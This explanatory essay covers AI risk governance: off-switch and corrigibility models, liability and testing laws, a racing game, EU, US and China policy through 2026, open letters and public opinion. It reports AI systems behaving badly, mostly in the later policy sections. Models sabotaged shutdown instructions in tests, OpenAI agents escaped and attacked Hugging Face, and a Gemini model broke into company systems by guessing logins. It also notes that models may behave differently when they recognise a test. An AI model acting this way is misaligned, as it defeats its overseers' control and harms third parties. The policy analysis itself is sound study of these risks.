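If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which yields an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant is avoiding the switch for the user's benefit, and she does worse if she insists on always being asked. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can sometimes make the machine ask less often. But if the assistant could tell her everything it had seen, it could always leave the decision to her.

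*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether such disobedience is desirable or a flaw. Voters who want a guaranteed off switch presumably want it to work even when the machine predicts that they are wrong to use it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a way to build AI that is corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. A corrigible system shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing its off switch, doesn't press the switch itself, builds only successors that obey the same rules, and otherwise does its job. Nayebi's system puts deference to people first, followed by keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its ordinary task.

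Suppose the restaurant assistant gets 100 points for waiting and loses 100 for going around the owner, while no task can be worth more than 20. For a task worth 10 points, waiting is worth 109 and acting is worth −90, even when the assistant is certain and the owner errs one time in ten. This also solves much of the problem in Carey's example, as long as the error affects only the task. If the error affected the reward for waiting, the problem would return.

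Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays limited even if the system learns these priorities slightly wrong, but developers still have to teach those priorities accurately to a real neural network. Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can determine whether a system altered by an attacker will ever break its rules, though checks over a limited period are possible. A system that always obeys isn't necessarily beneficial, because someone still has to press the switch at the right time.

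All of this describes idealised machines that calculate their best move, which today's chatbots don't do. But the AI Policy Institute cites controlled tests in which leading models sabotaged instructions to shut down. An off switch also can't help people who don't know they need it, and OpenAI didn't know before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A model that anyone can download has no single switch that turns off every copy.

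### Could a law force someone to invent the method?

Governments have often required safety improvements before industry knew how to make them, and engineers have then found a way. If that happened with AI, the lack of a method today would be a poor reason to delay a law.

Car exhaust is a good test of this argument. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, the US Congress ordered manufacturers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. No car on sale could meet that standard, and the manufacturers protested that they couldn't do it in time. The law worked, but later and less completely than Congress had ordered. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which turns much of the harmful exhaust into less harmful gases. But the government postponed the full standards, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide,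 and Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides.

The manufacturers had a head start that AI developers lack. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, so the law mainly pushed manufacturers to mass-produce something whose chemistry was already known. Regulators could also measure exhaust in grams per mile, so engineers could tell whether each prototype was better than the last, whereas nobody has a unit for friendliness. When the deadline slipped, the air stayed dirty for a few more years, but people could still correct the mistake.

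The example therefore supports pressure to fix measurable problems, such as how often a model resists shutdown in realistic tests. Even then, companies might train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to limit emissions during testing but not on the road.

### What a law can require instead

A law can require a company to do things that are within its power, even if nobody can guarantee the result. For example, it can require evidence before release that a model is safe enough, which puts the burden of proof on the company rather than the government. Medicines are regulated this way, and regulators approve some drugs although nobody fully understands how they work. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% of voters preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred a lighter approach. The comparison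 is limited because an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

A law can also require testing by outsiders who don't depend on the company for their income. They would need access to the model's inner workings as well as its answers, and tests that the developers haven't seen. Outside testing wouldn't remove the limits on what 1,000 tests can prove, but it would make it harder for a company to choose only flattering tests.

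Limiting how much a model is used reduces the harm from failures that testing missed. After 1,000 tests without a failure, releasing a model for ten million uses risks up to 30,000 failures, while releasing it for 10,000 uses risks up to 30. If all 10,000 go well, the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, and the company has a better reason to expand the release. This works only if someone would notice the failures and no single failure would be catastrophic. For the most dangerous abilities, a law could bar a model from certain tasks altogether, such as running a power grid without human approval.

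Making companies liable for harm doesn't require lawmakers to define friendliness in advance. If a company has to pay for the damage its system does, it has a reason to look for failures that no lawmaker thought of. A court can examine the harm to the people who ate the bad mussels without deciding what humanity would want if it knew more. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and after a takeover no court could make it pay anything, so for the worst dangers the law has to apply before a system is released.

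## What can governments do about the risk, and who disagrees?

Governments can make AI companies test their models, report accidents and pay for damage, and they can restrict the supply of AI chips. These measures cannot prove that a model is friendly, but they can make carelessness less profitable. By December 2026 the European Union probably had the broadest powers over the most capable models of any Western government. The United States, where most of the companies that build those models are based, relied largely on promises from the companies.

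### Why a careful company can lose

There is a sound economic argument for turning to government. A developer that spends an extra month on testing loses a month of sales, while most of the benefit goes to other people. For example, when OpenAI's agents got out in July 2026, they attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Suppose only two companies, A and B, build the most capable models, and each can be careful or race. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 1, because they take bigger risks and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. In the table, A's result comes first.

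| What they do | No rule | Penalty of 2 on both | Penalty of 2 on A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A is careful, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A races, B is careful | 4, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Without a rule, company A does better by racing, whatever company B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This can happen even if both chief executives worry about safety.

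A penalty of 2 on racing makes care the better choice. If B is careful, A now earns 3 by being careful and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and −1 by racing. Both companies therefore choose care and earn 3, which leaves them better off than without the rule. Any penalty above 1 would work, but only if companies expect to pay it. If the regulator catches only four racers in ten, a penalty of 2 averages 0.8 per racer, and racing is again the better choice.

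If B is in a country that doesn't penalise racing, it races whatever A does. A stays careful and gets 0, because racing would leave it with −1. The rule has therefore lowered A's payoff from 1 to 0 and raised B's by 3, and B is still racing. Opponents of American regulation make this argument about China. But the same payoffs also support an agreement between states, because if both governments impose the penalty, both companies get 3 again.

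The game assumes that racing alone is worth 4. Someone who thinks a racing developer could lose control of its own model would choose a lower number. If that danger lowers every racer's payoff by 2, the payoffs are the same as with a penalty on both, and a well-informed company would be careful without any law. Arguments about China are therefore often disagreements about whether the winner would control what it had built.

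### What each instrument can check

| Instrument | What it can check | What it can't check | Where it existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Whether a model can do particular dangerous things | Rare failures, and behaviour when the model doesn't recognise a test | By agreement in the US and UK; a legal duty in the EU |
| Outside audits | Whether a company follows its own safety procedures | Whether those procedures are good enough | EU; a new framework in California; the White House accord |
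| Incident reporting | What went wrong, and how often | Anything the company hasn't noticed | EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
| Liability | Who caused a particular harm and should pay | Harm that no company could pay for | General law in most countries |
| Licensing | Whether a developer meets set conditions | Whether the conditions are the right ones | Chinese registration of public chatbots; US export licences for some models |
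| Limits on computing power | How many chips there are, and where | What people compute on them | US controls on chip exports |
| Research funding | Whether researchers do the work | Whether they succeed in time | UK, US and EU |
| Treaties | Whether states keep their promises, if inspectors get in | Hidden sites and secret software | No treaty limits the most capable models |

Government testing institutes mostly rely on developers to volunteer their models. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no general legal power to demand a model. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to let the American centre review their models. A presidential order that month invited developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before wider release. That may be long enough to test whether a model can write attack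 software, but could be too short to find problems that build up slowly. OpenAI's agents, for example, left their first note for one another about two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Some laws also use computing power to decide which models to cover. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Such thresholds quickly become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could stay under California's threshold with a model that would have needed eight times as much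 computing at the start.

Neither the US nor the EU requires a general licence to develop AI. The US has come closest through trade law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for some of Anthropic's most capable models, with exceptions for trusted partners. An export licence controls who gets a model but doesn't make the model behave better.

Liability is harder to assign when one company builds a model and another uses it. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit says in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a model hacks a website after its maker has sold it. The EU shelved rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable. A separate directive that treats software as a product applies to goods sold from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim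 under it, so it wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position.

Research funding is the only instrument aimed directly at finding a method for making AI friendly, which nobody has yet, though it doesn't restrain anybody. AISI launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, a small sum compared with what the leading companies spend on building models. The results can also speed up the race to build AI. For example, training with human feedback, which made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, came partly from safety research.

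### Europe's powers, and their limits

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its maker up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Investigators can also interview a company's staff, and the official list of systemic risks includes loss of control (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

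A company with yearly sales of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' sales. Whether a fine that size makes it worth being careful depends on how likely the company is to be fined, and the Commission has moved slowly. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

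The Act may not cover the July attack. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, say the exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected". But Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

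Bloomberg's sources described a narrower argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The Commission's reading makes practical sense, because the best-known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. One of them was at Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing their login details, according to the journalist Joana Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. But a court might still read the exemption literally.

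Company reports haven't given the Commission a full picture either. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said in November that companies do report incidents, but that she had learned of some from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't solve that problem, which is one reason the Act also requires makers of very capable models to bring in outside testers and keep monitoring after release.

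The AI Office has about 125 staff to supervise all of this, which Benifei thinks is far too few. Large fines also have political consequences. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

### State laws and a one-page accord

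California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Loss of control counts as one if it kills or injures somebody. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it isn't clear that the law would have required a report.

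The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion takes in that much in less than eleven minutes, so the law probably works mainly through publicity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. In September 2026 California's governor also signed two bills creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

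Since August 2025, Illinois has banned anyone from offering therapy by an AI system in place of a licensed professional. A rule like this is much easier to enforce than a requirement that AI be friendly, because an inspector only has to find out what the system is doing, but it has little to do with the risk of a takeover.

At the federal level, companies have mostly made promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document in which companies agree to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee act on the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal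 means of enforcement and doesn't appear to cover the rest of the industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired a month before the standards they are meant to check are in place. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. This creates the same conflict of interest that financial auditors have, since an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

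The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. A company that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might be deceiving its customers.

Binding federal rules are also possible. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). One example he gave was Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The force has 120 days from 4 October, or until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

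### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, spread good testing practice, keep human judgement in control and create a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The channel could help if AI agents from one country attacked a company in the other. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company didn't know at first who or what was responsible, and a government in that position might suspect another government.

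Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the wording would still allow an officer to approve a machine's list of targets in ten seconds. China's official news agency gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

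Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. Disputes over chips remained unresolved after the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

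Xi sounds more open to common rules, and in July he called for a "symphony of international cooperation". But much of what he proposes is wider access to open-source AI. This could spread the benefits to poorer countries, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

The dialogue may help each side understand the other, but it doesn't penalise racing. A treaty could, if it included a way to detect cheating, even an imperfect one. Suppose both states promise to be careful, and each will start racing if it catches the other doing so. Using the payoffs from the two-company game, a cheat gets 4 if the other side doesn't notice and 1 if it does, while an honest state gets 3. Cheating also averages 3 when the chance of detection is one in three, so honesty is the better choice at any higher chance. Inspectors could probably detect cheating that often at large data centres,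 but they could miss a secret software improvement, which might fit on a laptop.

### Stop, slow down or adapt?

MIRI wants governments to stop the race, because Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think humanity wouldn't survive the first failure to control a superintelligence. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and require monitoring of large groups of advanced chips. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a national ban on superintelligence.

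A treaty would be worth even very large sacrifices if MIRI is right about the danger. If MIRI is wrong, the world would give up many useful models and accept years of intrusive inspections for nothing. The treaty would also require the US and China to agree on far more than they have so far.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to slow AI development without stopping it permanently. His September essay called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to Soares. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also supports this approach. The plan fits with the chip controls that Amodei has long supported, because a country with a big lead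 can slow down without falling behind.

However, companies that promise each other to be careful can still gain by breaking the promise, as in the game without a rule. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. So the companies would probably need a government to enforce their agreement, or at least to permit it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has proposed talks with the main companies about the pace of AI development, but she can't do much without American support.

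Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the view of superintelligence behind both plans. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories, and expect society to have time to adapt. They would strengthen the things an AI system might attack, for example by fixing software faults and giving AI systems only the access they need. They support incident reporting, but they oppose limits on who may build powerful AI, because they expect such limits to fail and to concentrate power.

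Their approach works against criminals as well as machines. The record from 2026 is mixed. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but at least two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing. Resilience also depends on surviving the first attack, so it helps less if a takeover could succeed on the first attempt.

The Trump administration sees restraint as the greater danger. Vice-President JD Vance has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), and Bessent calls American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Delay can do harm, because people may die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find sooner. Parts of the industry also resist regulation. Meta has refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose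 models, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed.

But the administration does limit exports of chips and models, which holds back foreign developers while leaving American ones mostly free to race. In the game, this is an attempt to be the only racer and get the payoff of 4. This strategy makes sense if the winner can control its models and the rival can't catch up, but both assumptions are disputed.

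Another objection comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has warned that companies could use safety to lobby for rules that act as a "moat" against competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a $5 million audit would hardly affect Google but could ruin a start-up. California reduces the problem by applying its main duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. But the regulator then deals mostly with a few very rich companies and may come to depend on them for its knowledge of AI.

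### A guardian with interests of its own

Governments buy AI, use it in war and compete with each other to have the best, although people who want them to make AI friendly usually imagine them as neutral guardians. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk.

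AI laws also tend to leave out the armed forces. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, lets countries exempt national security too. The public might not want these exemptions. In the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people preferred international rules to national ones more strongly for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or policing.

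Rivalry between states can get in the way of safety testing. After the US imposed export controls, the EU needed months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing, and an EU official told reporters that this could happen again. Washington had good reason to be careful with a model so skilled at hacking, but the delay also affected an ally that wanted to check the model's safety.

A government with effective control of AI could also become dangerous. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed whoever gave the commands, a small group could seize a country without many people's help. Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, warned of such coups in 2025. This would be a misuse of AI, and aligning AI more closely with the rulers' wishes would make it easier.

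Leaving AI to the companies wouldn't remove the danger, since a company could seize power in the same way and voters couldn't remove its managers. A more practical remedy is to separate the part of government that promotes AI from the part that checks it. AISI is currently part of the British ministry that promotes the country's AI industry. The US had a similar conflict with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated until Congress split the agency in 1974. The new regulator supervised power stations but had no authority over nuclear weapons.

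## How did AI risk become a political question, and has public concern changed policy?

The people who first wrote about friendly AI thought engineers would have to solve the problem, and they expected little help from governments or public alarm. Many of their successors began seeking that help in 2023, after chatbots had made AI famous. Public concern has since helped stop a measure that much of the AI industry wanted, but stricter laws have tended to pass only after lawmakers softened them enough for some developers to accept. Voters have had their clearest effect on data centres, which many dislike for reasons that have little to do with an AI takeover.

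### A job for engineers

In 2001 the Singularity Institute planned to build a friendly AI itself, so it didn't need a law. Yudkowsky explained why he preferred this kind of plan in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in a 2008 book co-edited by Bostrom. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some plans need everyone, because one dissenting group can ruin them, and he considered these unworkable. Plans that need a majority of voters or legislators can succeed, but they take decades of work and some luck, and history books tend to leave out the movements that failed. A local plan needs only enough talent and money for one task. Yudkowsky thought raising $100 million would be hard, but much easier than changing world politics.

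He did describe how a law might help. It could make researchers publish their plans for making AI friendly, or penalise them if their AI did damage. Some researchers would still make mistakes, so this would be enough only if the first AI couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of friendly AIs could protect people from the rest. Anyone who expects one system to become far more capable than all others can't rely on either condition.

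Yudkowsky was also wary of the form public alarm would take. In a 2007 essay on "fictional evidence", he complained that discussions of AI often begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, films that prove nothing but still shape what people think is possible. In another essay that year, he warned that politics makes people defend bad arguments for their own side. A mass movement would have brought him allies, but many would have held the film-based ideas he was trying to correct.

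Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) paid more attention to governments, partly as a source of danger. A state might nationalise a project it thought was close to success, or steal one from another country, and rivals in a race would be tempted to skimp on safety. Bostrom wanted developers to commit early to building superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He compared people to small children playing with a bomb. His closing chapter recommended more research on strategy and a community of capable people who take the long-term future seriously, but it didn't call for a protest movement.

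### Four open letters

Over the next decade, open letters asked for more and more.

| Date | What the letter asked for | Who was supposed to act |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Researchers |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if the companies refused |
| May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular |
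| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody in particular, though only governments could enforce it |

The Future of Life Institute published the 2015 letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter contained no call for new laws and no mention of extinction, so AI developers could sign it without criticising their own work, and many did. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

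In 2017 Yudkowsky argued in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that people would not react in time even if the danger became clear to many of them. He cited a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room while people filled in forms. 75% of people who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. A fire alarm lets people leave without worrying that they will look foolish, and Yudkowsky expected no event in AI to do the same.

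The 2023 letters may have helped make AI risk a political question, because a worried politician could now point to famous names. The March letter came from the same institute as the 2015 one, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than 30,000 people signed its call for a pause, but no leading company paused. Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company in July.

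Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and said states should be willing to use an air strike to destroy a data centre that broke the ban. Other critics thought the letter was too alarming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the harms of language models, replied that the letter described imaginary minds instead of addressing what companies were doing.

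The May statement, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no remedy, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could easily sign it alongside their critics. For the same reason, their signatures are poor evidence of which laws any of them would accept.

### Why researchers turned to the public

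AI risk became a political question partly because AI improved faster than many researchers had expected. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely, and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away.

MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy first, communication second and technical research third. It had come to believe that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it had learned from the events of 2023 that the public and officials were readier to listen than it had assumed. Its May 2024 communications plan aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide.

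MIRI had moved from a local plan, in the terms of Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, to one that needs nearly everyone to cooperate. The new plan could still be right, since a local plan is useless if nobody knows how to carry it out. Advanced chips also come from only a few factories, so a ban would need fewer governments to cooperate than Yudkowsky's old argument suggests. But one powerful state could still defeat the plan, which is the weakness he identified.

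Some people who worked on alignment opposed calls for a pause. In "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" (2023), the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would also slow alignment research, which needs capable models to experiment on. She argued that chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it ended. She also expected work to move to countries with looser rules. These objections are strongest against a short pause in a few countries. A long worldwide halt with controls on chips would avoid some of them, but is much harder to achieve.

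### From Bletchley to a proposed ban

Governments responded quickly to the warnings of 2023. In November, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England stating that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain set up the institute now called AISI. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the meeting had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI.

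Scientists and company heads, more than voters, seem to have persuaded the government to hold the summit, though public concern probably made it easier to act. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the three leading AI companies in May, and surveys that spring found many people concerned about AI but few who worried about it in daily life.

The mood among governments had changed by February 2025, when Paris hosted a successor summit called the "AI Action Summit". JD Vance said there that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement.

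The October 2025 statement, again from the Future of Life Institute, was an attempt to bypass governments that had lost interest. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Unlike the earlier letters, it made public support a condition for building the technology, but it didn't say how to measure that support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning more powerful AI was 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, so one side could claim the condition had been met and the other that it hadn't.

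### When do governments follow opinion?

"Effects of Public Opinion on Policy" (Page and Shapiro, 1983) examined clear shifts in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Chance would produce about half, so opinion seems to matter, although politicians may also have persuaded the public.

Majority support alone is a weak predictor of policy. In "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 state policies with public opinion in each state and found that policy matched the majority view only about half the time. Policy matched opinion more often on highly salient issues.

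In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to national policy. Even proposals with the support of about 80% of the public became policy only 43% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interests, ordinary citizens had almost no measurable influence. A later reply by other political scientists noted that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of these proposals, and that when they disagreed the rich won only 53% of the time. Ordinary people may therefore get much of what they want, though often because richer people want it too. The finding that American government is slow to adopt anything new still stands.

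Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), a study of corporate ownership rules in Europe and Japan, argues that business tends to get its way on technical questions that voters ignore, because politicians depend on its expertise and nobody punishes them for listening to it. When voters start paying attention, business loses much of this advantage.

Large majorities have supported AI regulation, but it has been a low priority for voters, and its opponents have been rich and well informed. Based on these studies, one would expect some laws to pass, mostly in forms that the companies can accept.

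### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After it was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

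Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

Support for SB 1047 in polls depended on who paid for them. In late August, the AI Policy Institute found 70% of Californians in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against after telling people that the bill could lead to fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups and drive jobs out of the state. Few voters probably knew enough about the bill to avoid being swayed by how a poll described it. A governor who saw both polls could reasonably have concluded that a veto would do him little political harm.

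A year later, Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, written by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It kept the earlier bill's requirement for safety plans but dropped the requirements for a shutdown capability and yearly audits. Anthropic endorsed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the RAISE Act.

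The public already wanted safety rules in 2024, so opinion can't easily explain why California's second bill succeeded after the first failed. Between the two bills, the text and the companies' attitude changed. Public concern may still have mattered by persuading developers that some law was coming and that they should help write a mild one.

### The Senate vote and the President

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a large budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Much of the industry wanted the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

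Public opinion had less influence on this vote than the count suggests. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and the ban was sure to lose. Many of the ban's opponents also had interests of their own. Governors and state attorneys general wanted to keep their powers, and Marsha Blackburn, who led the final revolt, came from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Campaigners for children's safety were also prominent, while fear of extinction played a smaller part.

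It was also easier to win than SB 1047, because the Senate only had to leave existing powers alone. Supporters of regulation were defending the status quo, which is usually an advantage in American politics.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December 2025 that sought to limit the states' power to regulate AI. He did so even though elections the month before had shown what Fortune (2025) called signs of an AI backlash, linked to electricity demand and the cost of living. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* found in a survey from February and March 2026 that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% said too little.

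That September Trump still vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported. But he signed the voluntary accord with six companies five weeks before the midterm elections. The timing suggests he felt some pressure from voters, but the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' own calls for caution are equally plausible reasons. He went against the majority on the main question of whether to slow down.

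### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, and AI was part of the campaign. According to *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026), Democratic groups ran advertisements in swing districts attacking Republicans for the 2025 vote to block state AI laws. Several of those Republicans lost. In the Texas governor's race, Gina Hinojosa unexpectedly beat Greg Abbott after promising to halt construction of data centres until the state passed rules for them.

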